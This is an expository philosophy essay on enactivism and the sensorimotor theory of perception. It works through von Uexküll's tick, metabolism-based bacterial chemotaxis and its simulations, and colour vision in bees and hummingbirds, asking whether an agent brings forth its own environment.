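# Enactivism and the sensorimotor theory of perception: does an agent bring forth its own environment?

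## What it means to say that an agent enacts its environment

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science. Enactivists hold that perceiving and thinking are activities of a whole living body in its surroundings, and they doubt that the brain does either by building an inner model. Many also make a stranger claim, that an animal enacts its environment, or brings it forth, through what it does, senses and cares about, rather than finding it ready-made. This claim dates from 1991. A related account of perception, the sensorimotor theory, followed in 2001 and shares much of the enactivist outlook, though its founders never accepted all of it. Philosophers still argue over what it means to say that an animal enacts its environment, partly because the claim can be read in at least three ways, one of which is close to a truism.

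A tick hangs from a bush at the edge of a meadow, a honeybee flies between the stalks, and a walker comes along the path. A surveyor could describe the meadow without mentioning any of them, by recording the height and spacing of the stalks, the wavelengths of light that the petals reflect, the temperature of the air and the chemicals in it. The surveyor would be describing the physical surroundings that all three share. An agent's physical surroundings are what is around it, described without reference to its body, needs or skills.

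The tick encounters very little of this, and nothing in its behaviour responds to the flowers or the path. The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll made the tick famous in philosophy. His *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934) describes a mated female who has no eyes and finds her way up a twig because her skin is sensitive to light. She waits there until the smell of butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot, bores in and fills herself with blood. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb up again. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that she will drink any fluid of the right temperature, so the taste of blood plays no part. After this one meal she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

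A bee encounters a different meadow from the walker, who sees flowers to pick and somewhere to sit. *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023) describes experiments in which Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues flew bees down a corridor with vertical markers on both walls. Changing the spacing of the markers changed how close the bees kept to one wall, and a further test ruled out overall contrast as the cue. Bees therefore steer by the motion of edges across their eyes, which their own flight produces. To a bee, a stand of grass is presumably a set of gaps that widen at some rate as she approaches.

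Von Uexküll uses the word *Umwelt* for the surroundings as one animal senses and acts on them. It includes everything the animal perceives and everything it brings about, which together form a closed unit. In a newer translation of his 1934 book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he describes the animal's environment as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and compares the tick picking out butyric acid to a gourmet picking the raisins out of a cake. In his later *Theory of Meaning*, a single flower stem plays different roles for a girl, an ant, a cicada and a cow, as Shores (2017) reports in *Summary of Jakob von Uexküll Theory of Meaning*.

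Von Uexküll went on to say that the surroundings from which an animal's Umwelt is cut are just our own human environment. He thought it was an illusion that one world contains all living beings. On this view, the surveyor's description describes one more Umwelt, the surveyor's own. A reader can accept his whole account of the tick without going that far, and still believe in one meadow that three animals sample in three ways. Enactivists think this picture leaves something out.

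### The claim of 1991

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the word "enactive" in its present sense. They describe cognition as "the enactment of a world and a mind", which arises from the history of what a being does. Their shortest definition of enaction is "A history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". Coupling is continuing two-way influence between an agent and its surroundings, in which each affects how the other changes. When a bee turns, for example, the scene moving past her eyes changes, and that change affects her next turn.

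Varela, Thompson and Rosch were writing against the view that the world's features are settled before anyone perceives them, and that the mind receives poor and partial signals from this world, builds a representation of its features and works out what to do. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in *Introduction*, a survey of the varieties of enactivism, call this view cognitivism. They trace its appeal to the computer, which in the middle of the twentieth century was the most intelligent object whose workings anyone understood. By the late 1980s cognitivists were having trouble with tasks that look easy, such as recognising an object or controlling a limb. Meanwhile, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had built machines with no central model of their surroundings. One of them, Herbert, moved around the laboratories of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found empty drink cans and took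 them to a bin, using a set of simple subsystems that could each inhibit the others. Varela, Thompson and Rosch cited Brooks's robots as an example of enactive cognitive science.

Herbert shows that an agent can get about without an inner picture of the room, but not that the agent brings forth the room. For that further claim, *The Embodied Mind* draws on three sources. The first is the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that subject and world are inseparable and each projects the other, which appears in a passage the book uses as its motto. The second is autopoiesis, a concept from earlier biological work by Humberto Maturana and Varela. It is the process by which a living cell produces its own parts and boundary and, in doing so, marks out the domain in which it can interact. The third is the doctrine of the Madhyamaka, or Middle Way, school of Buddhist philosophy that objects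 of cognition depend on their causes, on their parts and on the mind that picks them out as objects.

Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, restates the result as a denial that perception is directed at a world whose features could be specified independently of the perceiver's activity. The three meant this as a middle way, though it can look like idealism, the view that the world exists only in or for minds. An idealist begins with a mind and derives a world from it, whereas the 1991 formula takes neither mind nor world as given in advance. The formula alone does not settle whether such a middle position really exists.

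### Autonomy, sense-making and affordances

The biological half of the answer starts from what distinguishes living things from nonliving ones. A cell's metabolism builds its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the molecules that the metabolism needs. Netland (2022), in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*, gives two conditions that enactivists have drawn from such cases. The system must be operationally closed, which means that its processes form a network in which they enable one another. A closed system can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food. The system must also be precarious, which means that each process would run down without the others. A system that meets both conditions is autonomous, in that it keeps itself in existence through processes that depend on and sustain one another. It has to stay distinct from its surroundings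 while remaining open enough to feed, because complete isolation or complete openness would kill it.

Enactivists derive values from this, because some conditions are good and others bad for a system that must keep itself going, and no outside observer has to decide which. But autonomy alone gives only a crude scale. Netland, following the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo, points out that by this measure a creature sliding towards a cliff is doing as well as one sitting safely in a field, until the moment it dies. So Di Paolo added adaptivity, the capacity to register that things are getting worse and do something about it in time. Adaptivity allows for sense-making, which is an autonomous system's regulation of its dealings with its surroundings according to what is good or bad for its continued existence. The valence of something is its value, good or bad, for an agent. Enactivists would say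 the tick is making sense of her surroundings when she lands on something cold and climbs back to her twig.

How much to read into the "sense" in "sense-making" is disputed. Defenders of the idea deny that sense-making requires inner representations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* describes their dilemma: a thin notion of sense-making is believable for the simplest creatures but explains little about human minds, while a notion rich enough to explain more about human minds is hard to believe of the simplest creatures.

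An autonomous agent's enacted environment is the environment it brings forth by sense-making. As enactivists understand it, this environment exists as that environment only through the agent's activity. Being enacted is easy to confuse with being agent-relative, which is a weaker condition. A feature is agent-relative if one cannot fully specify it without mentioning a particular agent or kind of agent. The American psychologist James Gibson built a theory of perception on agent-relative features he called affordances, which are possibilities for action that surroundings offer an animal. A grass stalk affords landing to a bee but not to the walker, so one can't say what it affords without saying to whom. Yet the stalk would bear a bee's weight even while every bee in the district was asleep, so an affordance can be agent-relative without any agent's activity bringing it forth.

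Varela, Thompson and Rosch emphasized this difference themselves. In their reading, Gibson treated the structures an animal perceives as objective and settled beforehand, whereas they held that animal and environment arise together. Ward and colleagues take no position on whether this reading is fair to Gibson, but they agree that the enactivists make animal and environment depend on each other more than Gibson did. The two sides also disagree about whether it matters that the animal produces its own movement.

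### The softness of a sponge

In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) argue that to feel a sponge's softness is to know, in a practical and unspoken way, how the input from the fingers changes as one presses and the sponge gives. A rule of this kind, by which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves, is a sensorimotor contingency. They reject the usual account, in which sensors in the fingertips send a signal that some process in the brain turns into a feeling of softness, and point out that the fingertips contain no softness detectors. Pak notes that one could quantify the rule for softness, given the pressure that the hand applies and the area that the fingers cover.

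Their argument depends on what a person can imagine. Whatever brain process is proposed as the basis of felt softness, it still makes sense to ask why that process does not produce felt hardness. But nobody, they say, can imagine going through the whole pattern of pressing a sponge and having it yield while experiencing it as hard. That seems right about sponges. They extend the claim to red and blue, where it is less obviously right, since few people could name anything they do with their eyes that would tell the two apart.

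In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, the experimental psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë (2001) proposed that perceiving is exploring the world with practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensory input changes as we move. They wanted to explain why seeing feels different from hearing if both come down to nerve cells firing. Their answer is that the two senses follow different rules. When you turn your eyes, the image on the retina shifts and distorts; when you walk forward, it expands; and when you blink, it goes blank. None of this happens to sounds. Turning your head changes the delay between the two ears, and moving towards a source makes it louder without changing its pitch. These rules come from the sense organ, but others come from the object. A coin looks elliptical when it tilts, for example, and on their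 account the visual quality of its shape is the set of distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moved.

The rules linking movement to sensory change also hold for cameras, so O'Regan and Noë add that a perceiver must have mastered these rules and be using that mastery now. Their example is a missile tracking an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target's image moves right. A working guidance system is tuned to this and all similar regularities, while a broken one receives the same images but can't use them. On their account, conscious seeing also requires the perceiver to draw on this mastery in thought, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation adjusts to the red car ahead, but becomes aware of its colour only when drawing on the mastery in one of these ways.

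O'Regan and Noë give an example that bears on what agents bring forth. Suppose a person looks at a straight line and then moves their gaze along it. If the line is endless, the same receptors receive its image before and after, so the input does not change, whereas moving the gaze off the line changes the input drastically. This rule would hold even if the optic nerve were scrambled. The optics fit two different conclusions equally well. O'Regan and Noë conclude that the rule is "an intrinsic property of straight lines", which seems to imply that the line was already straight before anyone looked at it. Thompson concludes that what counts as a straight line for a perceiver depends constitutively on how that perceiver moves and senses, because what stays constant is a pattern in the coupling between perceiver and environment.

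### What each kind of enactivist takes to be enacted

The disagreement over the straight line divides the whole movement. Surveys usually distinguish original enactivism (which many call "autopoietic", a label that annoys those it describes), sensorimotor enactivism and radical enactivism. Netland offers a quicker way to sort them. In the broad sense, calling perception enactive means only that it is a kind of action or depends on action. In the narrow sense, used in 1991, it means that agent and environment define each other. Someone who holds only the broad view takes for granted that there is a perceiver and a world to perceive, and asks how action connects them.

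Original enactivists hold the narrow view. For them, an agent enacts both its environment and itself, and the qualities it perceives are among the things enacted. Autonomy therefore matters a great deal to them, because it is supposed to explain how an agent with a point of view comes to exist.

Sensorimotor enactivists hold that perceivers enact perceptual experience. Ward and colleagues find that they typically stay neutral on whether perceptible qualities exist apart from the perceiver's activity. Noë, however, wrote of such qualities that "We don't bring them into existence" and long resisted the idea that perceivers enact the world itself. Thompson reports that by 2021 Noë was inclined to accept that idea up to a point. O'Regan sees no need for autonomy and thinks that a machine with no biological life could perceive.

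Radical enactivists claim even less. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, the paper that launched this variety, pointed out that O'Regan and Noë describe the brain as "assuming", "judging" and "concluding" things about objects. Hutto argued that their account of practical knowledge had brought back the rules and representations they meant to get rid of. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without having mastered it, and sensorimotor laws may likewise describe what organisms do without the organisms ever consulting them. Hutto and Erik Myin later extended the criticism to sense-making. In their view, basic minds interact with their surroundings in ways that evolution and each creature's own history have shaped, without representing those surroundings truly or falsely and without creating meanings. Organisms enact cognition itself, in the broad sense that they act it out. Radical enactivists,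 too, take no position on whether anyone enacts the qualities of things.

So the claim that agents enact their environments belongs mainly to the original variety of enactivism. The other two provide evidence relevant to the claim and criticism from closely related views.

### Three readings of the claim

On the selecting reading, an agent enacts its environment by picking out some features of its physical surroundings and ignoring the rest. The standard example is the tick, which responds to butyric acid. Which features matter also depends on an agent's size. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins observed that gravity affects everything about a walking animal, from the skeleton to the circulation, while for a microbe the random jostling of molecules matters far more. Nobody disputes that agents select in this way. Even a cognitivist who thinks that the tick computes over inner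 symbols can accept it, since every sensor, including a smoke alarm, responds to some things and not to others. The acid was in the air, with all its chemical properties, whether or not a tick was there to smell it. If enacting were only selecting, the world would still be ready-made, and the word "enact" would add nothing to "select".

If enacting an environment means physically making it, the claim that agents do so is also hard to dispute as biology. Plant roots release acids that alter the soil and help the plant take up nutrients, and the metabolism of many organisms surrounds them with a layer of warm, moist air. This process, in which organisms physically alter the surroundings they and their descendants live in, is called niche construction. How it relates to enacting is an open question, because glaciers also alter their surroundings. An enactivist has to show that the alterations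 arise from an agent's sense-making and feed back into it.

The real dispute is over the remaining reading, the constituting one. On this reading, the agent's activity is part of what it is for the environment to have some of its features. Although von Uexküll talks of cutting out a piece, one of his examples points this way. When the two points of a compass, set more than a centimetre apart, touch the nape of someone's neck, the person feels two places. As the points slide down towards the back at the same spacing, the places draw together until the person feels only one. Von Uexküll inferred that a place in tactile space is "a gift from the subject to the things in its environment". A realist will answer that the distance between the points never changed and the skin of the back is just bad at detecting it. The enactivist replies that this changes the subject from places as the person feels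 them to distances in the physical surroundings. The two can agree on every measured distance and still disagree about whether the places the person feels are real features of an environment or poor copies of the physical distances.

To say how strongly something depends on an agent's activity, enactivists use a scale that de Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) first developed for encounters between people in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* A contextual factor affects how a phenomenon turns out, as a cold room might make the sponge feel stiffer. An enabling factor is necessary for the phenomenon but not part of it. For example, nobody would feel the sponge without blood in the fingers, but the blood supply is not part of feeling softness. A constitutive factor is part of what the phenomenon is. O'Regan, Myin and Noë consider knowledge of how the sponge gives under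 pressure to be constitutive. An opponent can say that pressing only enables the feeling, by getting the right signals to the brain.

The selecting reading needs only the two weaker grades. The constituting reading needs the strongest, and needs it to hold of the thing perceived as well as of the perceiving. Even if pressing is part of feeling softness, it does not follow that pressing is part of the softness. Someone could hold that perception consists entirely of bodily activity and still reveals what was there beforehand. To get from the first claim to the second, Thompson says that what counts as an object for perception is itself a stable pattern of interaction, so there is no further softness beyond that pattern. Anyone who thinks that a sponge on an empty shelf is already soft, and not merely such that it would feel soft to a hand, will want an argument for that step.

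Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that the scale's grades are not clearly distinct. This matters in practice because removing either an enabling or a constitutive factor stops the phenomenon. If an experimenter removes movement and perception fails, the experimenter does not yet know whether movement is an enabling or a constitutive factor.

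## A bacterium in a sugar gradient: when something counts as food

Enactivists often make their case with a single bacterium, a much simpler agent than a tick, in water that contains more sugar in one direction than in another. The bacterium has no nervous system, and it moves in so few ways that we can describe them all.

A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, thin filaments that stick out from the cell. When they turn counter-clockwise, the cell runs, travelling in a roughly straight line. When they briefly turn clockwise, it tumbles on the spot and ends up facing in a more or less random direction. The cell can't control that direction, only how often it tumbles. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, describe how this is enough for chemotaxis, movement towards or away from particular chemicals. Receptors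 in the cell's membrane bind molecules of an attractant, and a signalling system inside the cell compares the present concentration with the recent one. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps running. If it isn't, the cell tumbles and sets off again, perhaps in a worse direction. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it. The path of any one cell still looks aimless, and the drift up the gradient is clear only in a population. Because the cell responds to changes in concentration rather than the amount, this method works in both weak and strong solutions.

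In a steady gradient, the concentration at the membrane rises only because the cell is moving, much as a bee's own movement produces the moving edges it steers by. A cell held still would have no change to respond to. This gives enactivism little support, because the sugar was already more concentrated on one side before the cell arrived, and a realist can count swimming as an enabling factor in detecting that difference. The enactivist argument instead concerns the fact that the sugar is food.

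### What makes sucrose food

Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, distinguishes a living system's "environment" from its "world", terms that correspond closely to physical surroundings and enacted environment. The world has a "surplus of signification" that the environment lacks. A biologist can study how sucrose affects the permeability of the membrane, how thick the liquid is and how the flagella beat, but picks these out from countless other items because the cell as a whole is feeding. Without the cell, only chemistry is left. Varela writes that there is "no food significance in sucrose" except while a bacterium is swimming up the gradient and living on the sugar it takes in.

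Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A bacterium is an autonomous system, whose metabolism produces the parts and the boundary that keep the metabolism going.
2. An autonomous system has a perspective, because some of what it meets helps it to continue and some does not.
3. Physics and chemistry describe sucrose without reference to any such perspective, and being food is no part of their description.
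4. Sucrose is food only for something whose metabolism can use it to keep going.
5. So the sugar's significance as food comes from the bacterium.
6. A bacterium's environment consists of things with the significance they have for it.
7. So the bacterium brings forth its environment.

Few biologists would dispute that a cell makes its own parts. Varela says that such a self-producing system has a "perspective", meaning that it provides a standard by which an encounter with a molecule can go well or badly. This sense of the word doesn't require an observer inside the cell. A crystal provides no such standard, so sugar dissolving next to it is neither good nor bad for it.

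A chemical description of sucrose includes the facts that make it usable, even though it doesn't include the word "food". A chemist who also had a full description of the cell's metabolism could work out that the sugar would sustain the cell. Varela doesn't deny this. He says that the organism's world is built on physical regularities, such as the capacity of sucrose to form a gradient and cross a membrane. Because of this concession, some critics charge that his argument presupposes a given world after all.

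The claim that sucrose is food only for something that can use it is weaker than Varela's sentence, which ties the sugar's significance to a bacterium that is actually swimming and feeding. It is more natural to say that sugar in a sealed jar is food for bacteria because they would live on it if they could reach it, but Varela's sentence, taken literally, implies that it isn't food for them until the jar is opened. On the more natural view, being food would be agent-relative in the same way as a grass stalk's capacity to bear a sleeping bee. The difference is that being food is a relation to a process the organism carries out, its metabolism. A sleeping bee still has its weight, but nothing is food for a bacterium whose metabolism has stopped for good, because it is dead.

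All of this may show only that "food" is a relational word. Edinburgh would not be north of London if London didn't exist, but nobody says that London brings forth a feature of Edinburgh. A woman can become an aunt when a child is born on another continent, without anything happening to her. Sucrose may have become food in the same way when a bacterium first became able to digest it, without any change to the sucrose molecules.

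Unlike "north of", "food" has a valence, because food is good for whatever it feeds. The standard also comes from the organism. Petrol is good for a car only by the standard of somebody who wants to drive it, and a car can sit unused for years, whereas a bacterium that stops metabolising falls apart. But "poison" has all these features too. Cyanide is poisonous only to organisms whose metabolism it disrupts, it is bad for them by their own standard, and only living things can be poisoned. Most people would accept this without concluding that organisms bring forth worlds.

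The constituting reading is right about the narrow point that the organism's activity is part of what makes sucrose food, though not part of what makes it sucrose. To extend this point to the whole environment, Varela has to equate an organism's environment with things as they matter to it. Lewontin and Levins, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a version of this step when they write that "the physical world is not an environment", only the circumstances from which organisms can make one. A realist can accept this use of "environment" and still hold that the physical world exists independently of the organism. The better defence of the step is that it helps explain behaviour. If a cell's behaviour depends on how sugar affects its metabolism, a description that leaves out the metabolism will not explain that behaviour. Whether real bacteria work this way is a question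 for experiment.

### Why more sugar is better than enough

The steps above also don't explain why a bacterium should swim towards *more* sugar. Di Paolo raised this problem in a passage quoted at length in *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (Corris, 2020). A cell either is producing itself or isn't, so if there is enough sugar where it is, a spot with twice as much is no better by that standard. By the same standard, a cell that uses up sugar faster than it takes it in is doing fine until it dies, like the creature sliding towards the cliff. Varela had said that breakdowns prompt a cell to act, and counted a change in the concentration of some metabolite as a minor breakdown and a rupture of the membrane as a major one. Di Paolo argues that self-production alone gives no meaning to "minor" here.

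A cell can favour one survivable state over another only if it is adaptive, which here means that it monitors its own internal processes and corrects bad tendencies in time. A candle flame helps to sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it is not adaptive, because it does nothing differently when the wax runs low. Therefore, only systems that are adaptive as well as self-producing have the perspective on which the sucrose argument depends.

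This repair creates a difficulty with the example. Adaptivity requires a cell to monitor how it is doing, but the mechanism that makes *E. coli* run and tumble monitors the sugar outside. Egbert and colleagues summarise evidence, published by the biologist Julius Adler in 1969, that the cell's own condition makes no difference to this behaviour. *E. coli* was not attracted to some chemicals that it metabolises extensively, but was attracted to some that it cannot metabolise. Attractants still worked when the cells had another usable chemical around them. Some mutants were no longer attracted to a chemical that they could still metabolise. Adler concluded that metabolising an attractant was neither necessary nor sufficient for approaching it, and for decades most researchers agreed. On their view, metabolism builds the receptors and the flagella but does not influence where the cell goes from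 moment to moment. If this view is right, the value of sugar to the cell may help explain why its ancestors evolved the receptor, but not why the cell swims towards sugar now.

### A simulated cell that steers by its metabolism

Egbert and colleagues built a computer model to see how much a cell could do with the opposite arrangement. Their simulated bacteria have no receptors, and only the state of the metabolism affects how they move. The metabolism is a single reaction in which a catalyst turns a material resource and an energy resource into more of the catalyst, plus some waste. The catalyst constantly degrades, so a cell without resources loses it. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. The team placed 100 cells in an even grid on a square 200 units wide, where the resources thinned out with distance from a peak.

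The resulting strategy is cruder than that of *E. coli*. A cell short of catalyst seldom tumbles and wanders across the square. When it reaches a rich patch, it makes so much catalyst that it tumbles almost constantly and so stays there. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping and report that some real bacteria do the same. In later work, they found that adding one more reactant could turn selective stopping into true gradient climbing.

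In the basic experiment, the cells gathered around the peak. When the team spread a second pair of usable resources evenly over the square, the cells largely stopped gathering there, because they had enough wherever they were. In another experiment, cells gathered around two sources in different corners until the team added a chemical that made one of the resources unusable. The cells then left that corner but kept gathering in the other. In a further experiment, the cells moved away from a substance that blocked their metabolism, although they couldn't detect the substance itself. All these results match observations of real bacteria, and several of those observations are of the species *Azospirillum brasilense*.

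The experiment most relevant to the sucrose argument tested the effect of a cell's history. The team placed one necessary resource only in a strip on the left of the square and centred another on the right, where it was useless to any cell that had not yet picked up the first. Cells that had never crossed the strip kept running when they reached the right-hand patch, but those that had crossed it stopped there and stayed. The patch was the same for both, since the cells in this simulation did not use up or move any resource. In a final test, the team crossed two resource gradients at right angles and added a toxin. The 5,000 cells ended up where the whole mixture allowed their metabolism to run well enough, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

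Egbert and colleagues conclude that a chemical's significance for behaviour is a relational property, which depends on the cell's metabolism and its past. In the model, someone who knew every concentration on the square, but nothing about what a cell contained, could not predict where the cell would stop. The explanatory defence of Varela's step requires this kind of dependence.

It is less clear how far this applies to living cells. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction energies by hand, partly so that the model would display the phenomena they were interested in, and they left out the energy that movement uses. They also wrote in the rule that links catalyst to tumbling, so the model cannot explain how a metabolism comes to control movement. They offer it as a proof of concept. Varela thought that simulations could help a theory of life but could not reconstitute it. The simulated cells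 also don't quite have what Di Paolo asked for, since they respond to how much catalyst they currently hold and not to whether the amount is falling.

Varela's example fits some bacteria well, but it fits *E. coli*, the most closely studied, only in part. *A. brasilense* steers mainly by its metabolism, and chemicals that resemble its usual attractants do not attract it if it cannot metabolise them. Adler found that glycerol did not attract *E. coli*, which metabolises it extensively, but a later group observed attraction at similar concentrations. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, adds that *E. coli* cells without their usual chemotaxis machinery still show limited chemotaxis, which suggests that the species uses metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent mechanisms at once.

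### How a bacterium can be wrong about food

Adler's useless attractants also raise a logical difficulty. If an organism determines its own environment, it is hard to see how it could be wrong about it. Suppose a chemical resembles a sugar closely enough to bind to the same receptor, and a cell swims towards it but cannot metabolise it. An enactivist might say that the chemical is food in the cell's enacted environment because the cell treats it as food. Then the cell could never be mistaken, and even if it starved while surrounded by the chemical, we would have to say that it had food, which is absurd. But if the chemical isn't food, something other than the cell's treatment of it determines what counts as food, and a realist will say that this is ordinary chemistry.

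Enactivists reply by distinguishing what a cell seeks from what keeps it alive. A cell can seek a molecule without being able to metabolise it, which is presumably why Varela mentions both swimming up the gradient and using the molecule. The cell's metabolism sets the standard for what is good for the cell, but setting that standard does not make any particular molecule meet it. Swimming towards a chemical is an error if it takes the cell away from conditions in which it could survive. Enactivists call this kind of standard a norm of viability.

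In a 2013 model, Egbert defined such a norm exactly. A simulated cell's state consists of the amount of metabolic product inside it and the level of food around it. The state is viable if the cell would survive with the food level unchanged, and precarious if it would die unless the level changed. Egbert also made the cell burst if it grew too much, so taking in as much food as possible was not always best. One version of the cell aimed for a set level of food outside, another aimed for a set level of product inside, and another responded to whether the product was rising or falling. Each died in some conditions that it could have survived. A version that switched between tracking the food outside and tracking the trend inside survived in more conditions than any of these. So even a cell that responds only to its own metabolism can go wrong, and whether it does so doesn't depend on what any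 observer regards as food.

This answers the objection, but it concedes a point to the realist. Whether a molecule would keep a particular cell alive does not depend on whether the cell detects it or how the cell responds. A cell's enacted environment must therefore include food it swims past and poison it swims into, and an enactivist can't say that things matter to a bacterium only to the extent that it responds to them.

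The norm of viability is also coarse. In a dish with plenty of real sugar everywhere, a cell that climbs towards a useless attractant loses almost nothing, so by that norm it has hardly made a mistake. Yet its receptor seems to have misfired. The radical enactivists Hutto and Myin explain this by appeal to biological function. Thompson (2018), in a review of their book *Evolving Enactivism* that shares its title, describes their view that natural selection gave certain states of an organism the function of targeting things. On this view, a receptor that evolved because it led cells to nutrients fails in its function when it leads one to a useless chemical, however little harm is done.

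A toxin that none of the cell's ancestors met is harder for Hutto and Myin to explain. Egbert and colleagues point out that a cell steering by its metabolism could still retreat from such a toxin, and the toxin would be bad for the cell whatever its ancestors had lived through. Hutto and Myin could answer that selection favoured steering by metabolism in general, which would cover new toxins too. Thompson objects that they don't consider enactivists' long-standing arguments that selection cannot account for the norms of living things. Biologists may need both standards, one for whether a receptor is doing what it evolved to do and another for whether the cell is faring well.

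### Whether sugar means anything to a microbe

Hutto and Myin accept that sugar is good for a bacterium but balk at saying that it means something to the bacterium. They hold that a state has content only if it represents things as being a certain way when they might not be that way, and they use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to show that biological function cannot give a state content. Part of a frog's visual system has the function of making it snap at flies, but that function doesn't settle whether the frog represents a fly or a small, dark, moving dot, since the frog gets the same meal either way. One could also ask whether a bacterium's receptor represents sugar, food, or anything that fits the binding site. Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog targets the fly without representing it under any description, and that content comes only with public language and other shared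 symbols.

Thompson agrees that frogs and bacteria get by without inner representations, but thinks Hutto and Myin have accepted the definition of "content" used by the theory they oppose. He thinks content also includes how a thing appears to an agent, that is, which aspects of it stand out as relevant given what the agent can sense and do. These aspects belong to the coupling between agent and object, and are neither pictures inside the agent nor simply the object itself. This is plausible for people and perhaps for frogs. With a bacterium, it is harder to see what talk of appearance adds to the facts that the cell responds to rising sugar concentrations and can metabolize the sugar. If it adds nothing, then Thompson disagrees with Hutto and Myin about the bacterium only over what to call its interaction with sugar.

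Many enactivists draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who credited every living thing with a rudimentary concern for its own preservation and a desire for whatever promotes it. In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward (2016) argue that Jonas reached this view by knowingly reading features of human experience into all organisms. They add that science does not allow unexplained purposes in nature, so enactivists who want to reform cognitive science must either give up the inference from human experience or defend a different conception of science that permits it. They would return to Maturana's original theory of self-producing systems, which they think can accommodate human experience without projecting it onto cells.

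Several enactivists have disowned the claim that Villalobos and Ward object to. Varela, Thompson and Rosch wrote in 1991 that the "interpretation" they attributed to simple organisms was far from any kind that depends on experience. More recently, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Stapleton has said that an enactivist need not think a bacterium experiences the value things have for it, or that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense, which implies reflection and the possibility of doing otherwise. Two published commentaries on Villalobos and Ward's article defend enactivism in other ways. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is an ambiguous charge, and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to it too. According to *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, enactivism does try to give a rigorous scientific justification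 for its claims about purpose.

That justification presumably has to come from autonomy and adaptivity, and how much they justify depends on the claim. They make it meaningful to say that sugar is good for a bacterium and that the bacterium regulates itself accordingly. Varela claimed little more than this, and insisted that he implied no teleology when he wrote that a cell acts "so that" its identity might continue. Later enactivists speak of purposes that arise within the organism, and some say that its concern is to go on living. Villalobos and Ward have little to object to if "concern" only means that the organism regulates itself in ways that tend to keep it alive. But nothing in the chemotaxis experiments supports attributing something more like wanting to the bacterium, and felt emotion and mood are better studied in creatures that can report them.

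The sucrose argument works just as well with the modest meaning, since it requires only that some things are good for a cell and others bad. Retreating to that meaning is a problem only for those who hoped to find the beginnings of human experience in the bacterium. Froese and Di Paolo partly concede this when they admit that, even if sense-making correctly describes the simplest organisms, the notion needs to be specified further before it can distinguish one mode of sense-making from another.

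## Colour across species: properties that depend on the perceiver

"Food" is an obviously relational word, so a realist can easily accept that sucrose is food only for something that can live on it. It is harder for a realist to accept that colour depends on the perceiver. A tomato's redness seems to belong to the tomato as much as its roundness does, and people who call it red don't think they are talking about their eyes. If colour does depend on the perceiver, then so does at least one property animals see in their surroundings, as well as the value those surroundings have for them. Colour was one of the main examples of enaction in *The Embodied Mind*, and Thompson still relies on it.

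### What receptors let an animal tell apart

The nervous system receives only the strength of a light receptor's response. Suppose one type of receptor responds twice as strongly to green light as to yellow light of the same intensity. It then responds equally to a yellow light and to a green light half as intense, so an animal with no other type of receptor cannot tell these two lights apart. An animal with a second type that responds to green and yellow in a different ratio can distinguish them by comparing the two responses. The philosophers Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, give the usual test for colour vision, which is whether an animal can distinguish at least one pair of wavelengths whatever their relative intensity. An animal needs at least two types of receptor to pass.

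Most people have three types of colour receptor, called cones, which respond best to short, middle and long wavelengths. Honeybees also have three types, but theirs respond best to ultraviolet, blue and green light. A bee can therefore see ultraviolet markings on petals that people can't see, but deep red looks nearly black to it. Many birds have four types of cone, one of which responds to violet or ultraviolet.

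A fourth type of cone can add new combinations of cone responses as well as extend the range of visible wavelengths. People see purple when light excites their short-wavelength and long-wavelength cones much more than their middle ones. No single wavelength does this, so purple is called a nonspectral colour. When cone types are ordered by wavelength, three types include one pair that are not neighbours, while four types include three such pairs. *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (Stoddard, 2020) reports experiments in which the birds distinguished a variety of nonspectral colours. Measurements of plumage and plants also revealed many colours that would be nonspectral for a bird but not for a human. The experiments show which colours a hummingbird can distinguish, but not what those colours look like to it.

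A simplified example makes the consequences easier to see. Divide the spectrum into four bands and let each receptor read exactly one of them. (Real receptors have overlapping sensitivities.) Two surfaces reflect these shares of the light that falls on them:

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Surface B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the light has one unit of intensity in every band, each receptor's reading equals the share of light the surface reflects in its band. An animal that reads only the first three bands gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 from both A and B, so the surfaces match for it. They still match under any other lamp, because changing the lamp changes both sets of readings in the same way. An animal that reads all four bands also gets 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B in the last band, so the surfaces differ for it. Under a lamp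 that gave out no light in band 4, they would match for this animal too, even though the surfaces themselves would be unchanged.

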